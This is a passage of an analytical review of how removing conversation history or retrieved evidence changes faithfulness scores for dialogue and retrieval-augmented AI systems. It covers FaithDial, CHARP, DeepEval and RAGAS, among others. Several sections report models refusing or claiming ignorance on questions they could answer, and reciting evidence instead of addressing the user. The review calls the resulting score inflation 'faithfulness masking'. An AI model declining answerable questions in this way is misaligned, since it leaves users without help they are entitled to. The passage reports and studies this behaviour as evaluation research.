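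However, the effect depends on which words are removed. LongLLMLingua, a compression method that takes the user's question into account in choosing what to keep, reduced the rate for long texts to 24%, lower than with the full prompt. Cutting evidence can apparently help if most of the removed text is irrelevant.

Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, found similar results with a scoring method closer to Chawla's. They pruned the input to Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, with LLMLingua, a related tool, and had a judge model check each claim in the response against the original, unpruned text. The average score fell from 0.97 to 0.62 for summaries of scientific papers and from 0.93 to 0.49 for questions asked in a conversation about a Wikipedia section. On questions that require combining several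 documents, it fell from 0.80 to 0.45. When the researchers first narrowed those documents to the relevant paragraphs, the score stayed at 0.75 after pruning.

Both studies cover only one half of Chawla's experiment. They show that faithfulness falls when evidence is missing, but they didn't score how well the responses fit a conversation or test cutting only the history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) did cut the history, for four models including GPT-5.2, but graded the responses on quality and staying on topic, not on faithfulness to a source.

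Current models may behave differently from T5 when they lose their evidence. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was instructed to answer only from the supplied context. Given three passages that were true but off-topic, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no context and a different instruction, the same model got 83.7% of answers right from memory, so it had often declined questions it could answer. T5 had no such instruction and didn't tend to decline. A modern system given "Founded in the museum for and on" might tell the visitor that it couldn't find a price. That would be a much better failure than inventing one, but it might not raise the system's specificity score at all.

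The other half of the result seems more likely to hold when a model is told to stay within the evidence. That instruction helps prevent invented prices, but it can't supply a question the model never received. If anything, a model that follows it strictly has even less to say beyond the evidence itself when the question is missing.

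## Removing the conversation history from a dialogue benchmark

In *CHARP* (2024), a Huawei team led by Abbas Ghaddar removed whole turns from conversations in FaithDial, a benchmark created to rid dialogue data of made-up claims. Removing whole turns avoided the garbled input of the word-dropping experiment. The team also trained some models on shortened conversations, so that input with missing turns would resemble their training data.

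### How FaithDial made the wizards faithful

The human wizards in Wizard of Wikipedia often made things up, and models trained on their replies learn to do the same. In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) found unsupported material in 71.4% of the wizards' replies and judged only 20.9% faithful. To fix this, they hired crowdworkers, who rewrote 84.7% of the wizards' replies in 5,649 dialogues. Other workers checked 500 of the new replies and found 94.4% of them faithful.

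The workers had to replace anything the evidence didn't support with something it did, paraphrasing the evidence rather than copying phrases from it. They also had to fix replies that were faithful but ignored what the user wanted. The wizard now played a bot. When the evidence didn't answer the user's question, the bot had to admit this and still present the evidence in an engaging way.

In one dialogue, a user who is terrified of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The original wizard says it loves to surf, while the rewritten one says that a bot can't, that it is sorry to hear about the sharks, and then asks whether the user knew that a surfer can ride on the forward or deep face of a wave. The reply is honest and reasonably friendly, but the wizard could respond to almost any question this way, by apologizing and then reciting the evidence. In a sample of 45 dialogues, nearly half contained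 at least one question that the evidence couldn't answer.

The project also produced a classifier, the Critic, which takes the evidence and a reply, but not the conversation history, and predicts whether the evidence supports the reply. Dziri's team trained it on about 14,000 original replies that workers had labeled as hallucinated and 20,000 faithful ones, some original and some rewritten. It was right 86.5% of the time on similar data and 71.6% of the time on BEGIN, where the same model trained on MNLI scored 61.1%. Researchers report the percentage of replies that the Critic flags as unsupported, so a lower number is better.

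FaithDial also reports human ratings of conversation quality. Raters judged 200 replies from each of several models, and the results favor the new data. They found hallucinations in 55.8% of replies from T5 trained on the original wizards' replies, and in 23.2% from T5 trained on FaithDial. Cooperativeness, which covers whether a reply is coherent with the previous turn and tries to be helpful, rose from 2.97 to 3.63 on a scale of 1 to 4. Engagingness rose from 1.72 to 2.33. An extra training objective, which taught the model to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones, raised cooperativeness further to 3.79 and engagingness to 2.60.

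These are real gains, but the raters scored cooperativeness and engagingness only for replies they had already judged faithful. This excluded more than half of the replies from the model trained on the original wizards' responses, including any that were engaging but made up. The advantage also didn't fully carry over to other data. On two other dialogue collections, T5 trained on FaithDial was more faithful than T5 trained on those collections' own replies, but raters found it less cooperative (3.07 against 3.53 on one, 3.29 against 3.43 on the other).

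### What GODEL did without the history

Ghaddar's team used GODEL-base, a relative of T5 further trained on hundreds of millions of dialogues. They fine-tuned it on FaithDial with the full history, then tested it with the last three, two, one, or zero turns. They also trained separate versions on histories cut in the same ways. Besides the Critic, they reported BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the one a person wrote.

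| History in training | History at test | Flagged by the Critic | Similarity to evidence (BERTScore) | Overlap with human reply (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.3% | 80.5 | 15.5 |
| All | Last two turns | 0.3% | 80.6 | 15.1 |
| All | Last turn | 0.3% | 81.1 | 14.3 |
| All | None | 0.0% | 82.1 | 13.1 |
| None | None | 0.0% | 83.9 | 12.7 |
| None | All | 8.4% | 72.8 | 11.9 |

When the whole conversation history was removed, apparently including the user's latest message, GODEL's only input was a piece of evidence, which could not show what the user wanted. Yet the Critic flagged none of its replies, and they were closer to the evidence than before. The only score that got worse was the one comparing them with the human reply.

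The Critic's rate barely changed because it was already close to zero. More surprisingly, the model kept about 85% of its BLEU score without seeing anything the user had said. Assuming both teams computed BLEU the same way, it would even have beaten the plain T5 from the original FaithDial experiments, which had the full history and scored 4.3% on the Critic and 10.3 on BLEU. Evidently, a model can reproduce much of a typical FaithDial reply by paraphrasing the evidence, whatever the user asked.

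The version trained and tested without conversation history stuck to the evidence most closely. Its input was familiar from training, so this result is the best answer to the worry about garbled input.

The version trained without history but tested with it (last row) had 8.4% of its replies flagged, far more than any other. After reading some of the output, Ghaddar's team suggested that the model took the whole conversation for evidence and based its replies on that. This is a natural mistake, because its fine-tuning on FaithDial had paired each reply with the evidence alone. The Critic compared the replies with the actual evidence and flagged them. Cutting the history from the training data therefore improved the score only when the history was also missing at test time.

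### Questions that need the history

FaithDial could not show how much harm the missing history did, because so few of its replies depend on that history. (In some other studies, a shorter history helped.) Ghaddar's team therefore took 1,080 examples from FaithDial and edited them so that the right answer did depend on the conversation. The evidence in each now contains one fact that the user needs and one that is a distraction. Each example comes in an easy and a hard version, 2,160 in all, and the two versions differ only in the user's last message. In the easy version, that message contains everything needed to pick the right fact, while in the hard version some of that information is in the earlier turns.

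In one pair, the user mentions at the start that her sister is a baker in France. Several turns later, she wonders whether her sister could work in a different country with good opportunities for bakers. Only the easy version adds "other than France". According to the evidence, France has 34,000 bakeries, and Germany, where bread is a significant part of the cuisine, has about 10,000. The correct answer is that the sister could try moving to Germany.

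FLAN-base, another T5 relative the team had tuned on FaithDial, gave a passable reply to the easy version, describing Germany's bread and bakeries. In the hard version, it gave the figures for both countries, starting with France. The evidence contains everything in that reply, but France is the one country that can't be the answer.

The automatic scores barely differed between the easy and hard sets. The Critic flagged 0.5% of GODEL's answers as hallucinated on the easy set and 0.6% on the hard set. For FLAN, it flagged 1.7% and 1.9%. It also flagged 16.0% of the correct answers that the team's own annotators had written across the two sets, about 27 times the rate for GODEL's answers on the hard set.

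When people read the answers, they reached the opposite conclusion. On the hard set, they judged only 13% of GODEL's answers and 10% of FLAN's correct. They sorted the rest by type of error:

| Judgment on the hard set | FLAN | GODEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 13% |
| Repeats all the evidence, including the irrelevant fact | 49% | 36% |
| Repeats only the irrelevant fact | 20% | 31% |
| Claims not to know, then repeats evidence anyway | 14% | 12% |
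| Mixes the two facts into something wrong | 7% | 7% |
| Answers, but adds unsupported information | 0% | 1% |

The Critic was right about GODEL in a narrow sense, since people also found almost no invented information in its answers. About two thirds of the answers only repeated the evidence, or the wrong half of it, and a test of support does not penalize that. The false alarms were on the correct answers. For example, "She could try moving to Germany" takes only the country from the evidence. "She" refers to the sister mentioned in the conversation, which is not part of the Critic's input.

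### Was it the data or the metric?

Training on FaithDial may have led the models to ignore the user, and the Critic may be unable to detect when they do. Both problems seem to be real, but showing each one requires different evidence.

To isolate the effect of the training data, Ghaddar's team tested two copies of Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned one on FaithDial and gave the other three worked examples in its prompt instead. On the hard set, 67% of the fine-tuned model's answers repeated all the evidence, repeated only the irrelevant fact, or repeated the evidence after a claim of ignorance. For the model without fine-tuning, the figure was 9%.

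The tuned model still got more answers right, 27% against 13%, because the untuned model often added information that wasn't in the evidence. In 37% of its answers, the untuned model addressed the user's comment but included such additions, and another 32% were wrong in other ways, such as severe hallucinations. Tuning on FaithDial eliminated the unsupported additions, but it also reduced the share of answers that addressed the user's comment, with or without additions, from 50% to 27%. This is the same trade-off as before, but here it came from the training data rather than a change to the input.

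The claim of ignorance can be traced to FaithDial's rules. In another hard example, a user discussing cupcakes asks for the most popular topping. The evidence covers both pizza (pepperoni) and cupcakes (chocolate icing and sprinkles). The untuned Llama gave the cupcake toppings. The tuned Llama replied that it couldn't say, but that it did know pizza's most popular topping is pepperoni. FaithDial's workers wrote this kind of reply when the evidence didn't answer the question, but here the evidence did answer it.

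Ghaddar's team concludes that the tuned models ignore the conversation history, but the results on the easy set suggest that some of the failure on *CHARP* is due to an unfamiliar kind of evidence instead. A model that ignored only the earlier turns should do well on the easy set, where the last message is enough. But FLAN got just 23% of the easy questions right and GODEL 21%, and they repeated the evidence about as often as on the hard set. Either they ignored the user's last message too, or they had never learned to choose between facts. FaithDial gives a model little practice in choosing, because a wizard had already picked the evidence to suit the turn, and using all of it is normally fine. The team included the easy set partly to detect such a mismatch between the training data and the new task, and the human ratings suggest that there was one.

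The case against the Critic doesn't depend on how anyone trained the models. The team also gave the three-example prompt to ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and to Mixtral, an open-weight model. On the hard set, the verdicts of people and of the Critic compare as follows:

| Source of the answers | Correct, according to people | Flagged by the Critic |
|---|---|---|
| GODEL, tuned on FaithDial | 13% | 0.6% |
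| FLAN, tuned on FaithDial | 10% | 1.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned on FaithDial | 27% | 3.7% |
| Mixtral, three examples | 64% | 16.3% |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 56% | 22.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, three examples | 13% | 54.0% |

The Critic's score favors GODEL over Mixtral, although Mixtral was right about five times as often. Some of the Critic's flags on Mixtral were justified, since people found unsupported additions in 14% of its answers. But the Critic flagged Mixtral at almost the same rate as the annotators' correct answers (16.0%), which contained no such additions. The Critic is useful for comparing the three untuned models, which it ranks in the same order as people do, but it fails when the comparison includes models that have learned to recite.

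Besides lacking the history, the Critic is very sensitive to wording. Raters of Mixtral and ChatGPT noticed that these models often paraphrased the evidence without changing its meaning, and Ghaddar's team attributes part of the high flag rates to this. On ordinary FaithDial examples, the Critic flagged 2.0% of the tuned Llama's replies and 72.9% of the untuned one's, though their similarity to the evidence differed much less, at 73.1 and 59.5. The Critic can also miss many hallucinations. It flagged 4.3% of the replies from T5 trained on FaithDial, while raters in the original study found hallucinations in 23.2% of a sample from that model.

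A judge that receives the history can avoid the reversal. Ghaddar's team gave GPT-4-turbo the whole conversation, the evidence, the correct answer and the list of error types, and asked it to sort the systems' answers as the people had. Its agreement with them was between 0.84 and 0.92 for all six systems, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The correct answer must have helped a lot, and a developer checking live conversations won't have a correct answer to give the judge.

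Researchers still use FaithDial and the Critic. In *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of a language model called Dream to make it hallucinate less, and tested the result on FaithDial. The hallucination rate fell from 92% to 74% when measured by the Critic, and from 93% to 50% when judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two rates for the original model were almost the same, but the improvement was more than twice as large with Claude as the judge. The paper reports both results, which at least lets readers see the disagreement.

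### CHARPEval and newer models

The systems tuned on FaithDial were mostly small and are now old, so it would be useful to know whether later models also choose the wrong fact. Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARPEval*, turned the same 2,160 examples into a multiple-choice test. Annotators wrote five wrong answers to go with each correct one. In one example, a user who has been talking about baking bread asks what ingredients she needs, and the evidence lists those for cake and for bread. The wrong answers are of these kinds:

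- an irrelevant fact from the evidence (the ingredients for cake)
- a true statement that isn't in the evidence but shares words with the correct answer (bread and water make a simple meal in hard times)
- a well-known fact about the right subject (what bread is)
- a well-known fact about the wrong subject (when people serve cake)
- a stock phrase ("The best thing since sliced bread.")

The program appends each of the six answers in turn to the conversation and the evidence, and calculates the model's perplexity on the resulting text. The answer with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one that makes the text most predictable to the model, counts as its choice. Random guessing would score about 17%. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the test takes little compute and is exactly repeatable, and it doesn't rely on a judge model that could go out of date.

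The team tested 13 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Mistral families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The best score on the hard set was 49.8%, from Qwen2.5 32B with three worked examples in the prompt. The best on the easy set was 51.7%, from a Mistral model. When given no examples, Llama-2-7B without instruction tuning got 10.4% of the hard questions right, which is worse than guessing.

All 13 models made the same mistake most often, which was to choose the irrelevant fact from the evidence. Qwen2.5 72B, with no examples, did this 33% of the time and chose the true statement from outside the evidence only 1% of the time. FaithDial's rewritten replies are unlikely to be the cause, because none of these models had been through the FaithDial tuning in the earlier experiment. The models had learned to stay within the evidence, but they were much worse at identifying which part of it the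 user needed.

The 50% shouldn't be taken too literally, because a model could write a good answer and still rate the annotators' wording as less natural than a sentence copied from the evidence. Mixtral's written answers to the hard questions were right 64% of the time in the earlier study, and what seems to be the same model scored 46% to 50% on *CHARPEval*. Scores on the easy and hard sets also differed by only a few points, so the test can't mainly be measuring whether models use the earlier turns. Ghaddar and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, partly because strong models had already done well at writing answers to these questions. Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models, which would probably do much better.

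*DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in somewhat newer models. It gave ten models a flowchart for diagnosing faults in factory equipment and a conversation in which an operator works through it. At some point, the operator reports or asks something that the flowchart doesn't cover. The model should then say so, ask for clarification or pass the problem on. The models invented a step in only 2.2% to 8.6% of these cases, but in 15.7% to 67.4% they recommended a step from the flowchart that the operator's message gave no reason to take.

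The models in this experiment had the full flowchart and the full conversation. But a check that only looks up the recommended step in the flowchart would miss the same errors as the Critic. It would rank GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, first of the ten because that model invented the fewest steps. In 43.1% of the cases, GPT-OSS 120B sent the operator to a step that didn't apply.

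## Removing or changing the evidence in retrieval systems

Removing evidence lowered T5's attribution score, but it can raise a retrieval system's faithfulness score, even when no evidence is left. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan compared five ways of finding passages for 250 biomedical questions. They also ran the system once with no passages, and that run scored highest on faithfulness.

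The answers had to come from summaries of medical research papers. Each retrieval method retrieved 10 passages per question from a collection of about 45,000. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers and also graded them, using DeepEval's metrics. Contextual precision, in the table below, measures how much of the retrieved text was relevant to the question.

| Retrieval method | Contextual precision | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
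|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning | 0.809 | 0.897 | 0.695 |
| Search by meaning and keywords | 0.817 | 0.893 | 0.696 |
| Search, then rerank the results | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 |
| Search with several rewordings of the question | 0.671 | 0.897 | 0.680 |
| Search for varied passages | 0.824 | 0.893 | 0.658 |
| No passages | 0.000 | 0.978 | 0.287 |

Answers generated without passages scored higher on faithfulness, by too much to be due to chance. Their 95% confidence interval is 0.965 to 0.990, compared with 0.879 to 0.922 for the best retrieval method. But these answers were much less relevant to the questions, and Bal and Puhan rightly call the high faithfulness score a measurement artifact.

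### An empty source contradicts nothing

Bal and Puhan explain that DeepEval by default marks down only contradicted claims, and an empty text can't contradict anything. Confident AI, the company behind the toolkit, gave the same rule on an older page, adding that the metric is "more concerned with contradictions" than with hallucination in the model itself. That page lists no option for withholding credit from ambiguous claims. Yet in their methods section, Bal and Puhan describe the metric as checking whether the context supports every claim, which is a stricter test.

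A developer's blog post gives a worked example. The developer, eyanpen, in *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, asked a retrieval system how a 5G network sets up a data session. The system gave a detailed technical answer, but the retrieved text held only tables of contents from the relevant standards. DeepEval's judge model can mark each claim "yes" (consistent with the text), "no" (contradicted by it) or "idk" (the text doesn't settle the matter). It marked all 20 claims "idk". The default formula subtracts only the contradicted claims:

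score = (20 − 0) / 20 = 1.00

If the option to penalize ambiguous claims were on, the formula would also subtract the 20 undecided claims, giving a score of 0. That score better describes an answer with no support, but the option would also penalize reasonable summaries. In another of eyanpen's examples, the retrieved text described each step of the procedure, and the answer summed up the steps as close cooperation among several parts of the network. The judge marked this "idk" because no sentence in the text stated it directly.

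The default rule also makes the other five faithfulness scores hard to interpret. They stayed between 0.893 and 0.902 while contextual precision varied from 0.671 to 0.852. Bal and Puhan conclude that their prompt, which told GPT-4o-mini to use only the retrieved passages, prevented hallucination regardless of the passages' quality. That may be true, but the scorer could also have missed many unsupported additions in these answers, since it gave 0.978 to answers with no source.

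### Some of the answers were probably refusals

The 0.978 may also be explained by an instruction in the same prompt, which told GPT-4o-mini to say "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if the documents didn't contain enough information. The run without passages had no documents, so a model that followed the instruction would have given this reply to all 250 questions. The reply makes no medical claims that a judge could mark as contradicted.

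Refusals would also help explain the drop in answer relevancy, since a refusal doesn't address the question. If every refusal scored zero for relevancy and the other answers scored 0.695, as they did with ordinary search by meaning, roughly 59% of the answers would have to be refusals to produce the average of 0.287. Bal and Puhan don't report how many questions GPT-4o-mini refused, but they describe the answers as coherent but generically biomedical, which suggests that it attempted at least some of them.

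DeepEval's default rule can give both kinds of answer a perfect score, even though a model that makes up a drug dose without a source has failed and one that responds that it has no source has followed its instructions.

Other experiments suggest that many models do follow this kind of instruction. The model in *In RAG We Trust?*, which declined every question when its passages were off-topic, also declined some easy questions when an ordinary search missed the right passage. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages, but "Not enough information" when given retrieved passages and told to use only those. Overall, it was about six percentage points more accurate with no passages than with those from the ordinary search.

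If faithfulness means only the absence of hallucinations, a model that refuses every question scores 100%. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) calls the resulting error "Faithfulness Masking". The researchers hid facts in long documents and asked models to find them, with and without an instruction not to make anything up. The instruction raised most models' faithfulness scores close to 100%. The researchers attribute ChatGPT-5-mini's high scores on the harder documents to refusals, because the model also failed to report facts that were there.

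### What happens when the scorer requires support

Removing all the evidence lowers faithfulness scores when the scoring rule requires support. *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (2026) compared two retrieval methods with a system that answered 84 questions from memory. Both retrieval methods scored above 0.97 for faithfulness, and the system without retrieval scored 0.007.

This gap, which the researchers treat as their strongest evidence that retrieval contributes more to the answers than citations, supports that conclusion less than they suggest. The scorer probably also had no passages for the answers from memory, so it could find no support for them even if every one was correct. The 0.007 would then be as much a product of the scoring rule as the 0.978 was. A better test would score the answers from memory against the passages that the retrieval methods found. If many of the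 claims had support there, the model already knew much of what retrieval supplied.

The amount of evidence also affects the score when there is some left. Guo, Wang and Wang (2026), in *AdaGATE*, compared methods for choosing which passages to pass to GPT-4o-mini. They used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer depends on two Wikipedia paragraphs. For grading they followed ARES, an evaluation method that covers the relevance of the retrieved text as well as the faithfulness and relevance of the answer, with GPT-4o as the judge. Four of the methods did as follows on the unaltered data:

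| Method | Documents passed on, on average | Precision of the documents | Correct answers | Answer faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL-RAG (three rounds of search) | 1.0 | 0.808 | 68.5% | 0.23 |
| AdaGATE (one round of search) | 2.9 | 0.555 | 63.0% | 0.51 |
| Basic retrieval | 3.0 | 0.559 | 58.5% | 0.44 |
| Adaptive-k | 8.6 | 0.278 | 69.0% | 0.63 |

SEAL-RAG and Adaptive-k gave almost the same share of correct answers, but Adaptive-k scored nearly three times as high for faithfulness. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to Adaptive-k's larger context, because a larger set of documents is more likely to include at least one that supports the answer, even if most are irrelevant. They add that GPT-4o-mini often abstained because SEAL-RAG gave it too little information, and that the judge marked abstentions as unfaithful.

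Most of SEAL-RAG's low score, though, must come from answers whose support the judge couldn't find in the single document, rather than from abstentions. Since 68.5% of its answers were correct, at most 31.5% were abstentions. Even if all of those scored zero, they would explain less than half of the gap between 0.23 and 1. In one example, the question was whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. SEAL-RAG found documents on both men but discarded the one about Wood before GPT-4o-mini wrote its answer. The model correctly answered that both were American, but the remaining document could support only half of that answer.

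Guo and colleagues describe Adaptive-k's faithfulness score as inflated. The score doesn't measure how much irrelevant text the system retrieved, but it isn't false, because an answer supported by one of eight documents is still supported. The problem is comparing systems whose answers the judge checked against different amounts of text.

When the researchers added paraphrases of the relevant passages to the collection, Adaptive-k passed 14.1 documents per question to the language model. Its precision fell to 0.109, but its faithfulness rose to 0.68. (The researchers write that the ARES scores dropped sharply, but their full results show all three rising.) Accuracy also rose, to 72.5%, so some of the extra text was useful.

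### Removing the evidence for part of a question

Mohammadi removed evidence more selectively, leaving out the reference material for some parts of his three-part questions. One question asks whether a migrant to the UK must pay a health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether it covers the family. In one version, the material covers only the surcharge and the family's entitlement. Nothing in it establishes that healthcare will be free for everyone, though it is tempting to conclude that.

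When the prompt supplied only the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something. The rates fell to 0% and 6%, but the added sentence also led Llama to withhold an answer on 7% of the parts the material did cover. The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no".

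Mohammadi labeled 20 responses by hand and found unsupported claims in 15 of them. RAGAS flagged all 20, and no cutoff on its scores would have separated the 15 from the other five. Mohammadi's own judge model, which was instructed to accept a response's admission that information was missing, matched the hand labels on 19 of the 20.

Mohammadi doesn't consider this a flaw in RAGAS, which measures whether a response stays within its context. The sample is tiny and one person labeled it, but it is enough to show a problem for experiments that remove evidence. If a system loses part of its source and says so, that admission can lower its RAGAS score even though the system invented nothing, but it wouldn't lower the score under DeepEval's default rule.

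### When cutting or changing the evidence lowers the score

Supplying less text does not always raise faithfulness. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tested 122 combinations of retrieval components on 56 questions each. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers and graded them with RAGAS. The combinations that shortened the retrieved text with LLMLingua averaged 0.702 for faithfulness, against 0.775 for those that didn't. Levy's team thinks compression removed information the answers needed.

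The combinations also differed in other ways that the design didn't fully balance, so compression may not account for the whole gap. In a separate test that switched on only context compression, faithfulness rose by 0.01. Extra checking did harm in a similar way to compression. Levy and colleagues found that faithfulness was highest with the automatic checks for hallucination and answer quality turned off, because these checks could trigger a cleanup that discarded supporting passages. In one example, it discarded 14 of 15.

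Łajewska and colleagues also tested xRAG, which replaces the words of a passage with a numerical code the size of a single token (roughly a word). They found that this heavier compression made responses less faithful, and that LLMLingua did less harm because it keeps some of the original words.

Searching only part of a collection can also lower accuracy and faithfulness. In *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) used a router to predict which category of documents a question belonged to, then searched only that category. On a collection built from nine public sources, the router's first choice was right only 33% of the time. Correct answers fell from 78.2% to 56.4%, and faithfulness fell from 0.77 to 0.56. Faithfulness also fell on two other public collections, from 0.51 to 0.43 and from 0.38 to 0.25.

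A less restrictive version combined results from the most likely categories with a search of the whole collection. On the nine-source collection, this raised correct answers to 82.7%, but faithfulness still fell, to 0.69, so anyone choosing by faithfulness would have rejected the more accurate system. The judge was a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. In another part of the study, its scores for individual answers agreed only weakly with a human rater's. Subedi and colleagues therefore trust it to show which system is more faithful, but not by how much.

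Better retrieval doesn't reliably raise faithfulness either. Across 113 of Levy's combinations, the correlation between retrieval quality and faithfulness was −0.01. When the researchers enlarged one pipeline's collection from 25,000 to 200,000 documents by adding irrelevant ones, the pipeline's retrieval score fell from 0.877 to 0.789, and the share of its answers that exactly matched the reference from 16.3% to 9.3%. Faithfulness rose slightly, from 0.767 to 0.793.

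This rise may be noise, since the test used only a few dozen questions and the other three pipelines showed no clear increase. Levy's team suggests that the larger collection may contain other documents that support the answer, or that GPT-5.1 may write safer, less specific answers when its sources are poor. They also note that faithfulness can rise simply because the answer and the retrieved text both become vaguer.

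### Cutting the generator's text or the scorer's

Many of these results look contradictory because "removing the evidence" can mean shortening the text that the generator reads, the text that the scorer reads, or both. Chawla's team shortened only T5's text and gave the entailment model the full evidence. Retrieval systems usually give the passages to both the generator and the scorer, so a run without retrieval removes them from both.

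The effect of shortening only the scorer's text follows from the two claim rules. Suppose an answer makes *n* claims, and the evidence *e* supports *s*(*e*) of them and contradicts *c*(*e*). The scores are:

*F*(supported) = *s*(*e*) / *n*

*F*(not contradicted) = 1 − *c*(*e*) / *n*

If complete statements are deleted from the scorer's copy of the evidence and the answer is left unchanged, an accurate judge can't find any new support or contradictions. Neither *s* nor *c* can rise, so the "supported" score can't rise and the "not contradicted" score can't fall. With no text left, both counts are zero and the scores are 0 and 1. The scores of 0.007 and 0.978 are very close to these limits.

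Shortening the generator's text has less certain effects, because the answer itself changes. In general, we should expect the following:

| Who gets less evidence | Score under the "supported" rule | Score under the "not contradicted" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Generator only | Usually falls, as the system fills gaps from memory | Usually falls less, since only claims that conflict with the full text lose marks |
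| Scorer only | Falls or stays the same | Rises or stays the same |
| Both | Stays high if the system keeps to the remaining text, and falls toward 0 if it answers from memory | Usually rises, and reaches 1 when no text is left |

An exception is deleting irrelevant text, which may improve the generator's output, as Zhang's team found with LongLLMLingua. Refusals can also raise or lower the scores, depending on how the judge treats them.

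The museum example shows all three cases. With the full evidence, the system gives the good answer, which makes two factual claims, that entry is free for under-18s and that the museum closes on Mondays. We can ignore the advice to pick another day. The answer scores 1 under both rules. Now suppose somebody deletes the words about free entry.

- If only the generator's copy loses them, the visitor may get the invented price, which scores 0 under both rules because the scorer still has the full sentence.
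- If only the scorer's copy loses them, the visitor still gets the good answer. It drops to 0.5 under the "supported" rule, because the claim about free entry has lost its support, and stays at 1 under the "not contradicted" rule.
- If both copies lose them, the visitor may get the invented price. It scores 0 under the "supported" rule and 1 under the "not contradicted" rule.

In this example, the "not contradicted" score is therefore reliable only when the scorer keeps the full text. The "supported" rule penalizes the invented price in every case, but it also penalizes a good answer when the scorer's copy is incomplete.

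Among the compression studies, Łajewska's is the easiest to interpret. Her team checked every response against the original text, so the lower scores mean that the responses were less faithful to it. Levy's result is more ambiguous because the paper defines faithfulness as support from "the context", which could mean the original passages or the compressed ones. If GPT-5.1 graded against the originals, compression made the answers worse. If it graded against the compressed text, some answers may have been as good as before but scored lower because compression had removed the words that supported them.

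Bal and Puhan could separate the two effects by regrading their existing answers against the passages that one of the retrieval methods found. Invented claims could then conflict with those passages, although refusals would still need to be counted separately. Regrading would be cheap, since the whole experiment cost about $11.

Researchers can also remove evidence so that the right response is known in advance. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with two versions of a text. One contains the information needed to answer, and the other changes that information slightly so that the question can't be answered. A model passes only if it answers from the first version and abstains on the second. It therefore can't pass by always refusing or by answering from memory, even if its answer is correct.

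## Telling a real improvement from a trade

Cutting a model's input can also improve its answers, because an old conversation may contain mistakes, abandoned plans and topics the user has moved on from. If a system's faithfulness score rises after a cut, its developer can fairly argue that the higher score reflects better answers. Several studies from 2026 support this argument, though they also show that the same cut can ruin other answers.

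### How much history a model needs

The main evidence comes from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, by Jenny Huang and colleagues at MIT and IBM. They used 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds from WildChat and ShareLM, two public collections of people's chats with language models. GPT-5.2 and three smaller open-weight models answered the users' messages with the full history and with four reduced versions of it:

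- all the user's messages, with each past reply cut to a one-sentence summary
- the last exchange only
- all the user's messages, with a placeholder for each past reply
- no history at all

Every version kept the user's latest message intact, whereas Chawla's team had dropped words from it too.

GPT-5, the judge, received the whole conversation and two answers in random order, one written with the full history and one with a reduced version. It picked a winner or declared a tie, once for quality and once for staying on topic. One of the researchers repeated 80 of these judgments by hand and agreed with GPT-5 in 74 cases on quality and in 75 on staying on topic.

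Using either the one-sentence summaries or only the last exchange kept all four models on topic about as well as the full history did, and matched it on quality for three of them, often with about an eighth of the text. Replacing past replies with placeholders matched the full history on topic for two models and on quality for one. Deleting all the history was substantially worse in every case. The team's standard for a match was generous, since it allowed a gap of up to ten percentage points between the two confidence intervals.

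Many messages don't need the conversation history. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as new, self-contained requests, such as "Describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film." Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply ("Use Python instead of Java for the code example"), which often gives a model enough to write a new answer from scratch. The remaining 33.1% referred back without saying what to change, as in "Reflect on your response."

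Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, measured the effect of deleting everything except the final message. GPT-5.4-mini answered the last message of 180 conversations with and without the preceding conversation, and a judge model given the full conversation graded the answers. Without the history, answers scored 0.49 points lower on a 0–4 scale of how well they satisfied the request. In 44.7% of cases, the two answers differed in a way that could change what the user does next.

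A summary of at most 160 words shrank the satisfaction gap to 0.01 points, but 30.8% of the answers still differed materially from those written with the full history. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation. Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition, so we don't know how often two answers from the same full history would differ.

### Context pollution

A shorter history can also be better than a full one, because a model's own earlier replies can mislead it. Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for errors, made-up facts or habits of style that carry over from an earlier reply into later ones. In one of their examples, a user asks for code that uses UMAP, a data-analysis method, then asks for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model copies a UMAP setting from its earlier reply into the new code, which introduces a bug. It writes correct code when that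 reply is left out of the input.

The same thing could happen at the museum. Suppose the system has already told the visitor that children's tickets cost £6, and she now asks about bringing a third child. With its earlier reply in the input, the system may well answer £18. If somebody deletes that reply, the system has only the museum's sentence to use and is more likely to say that entry is free. Its faithfulness score rises, and the visitor gets a better answer.

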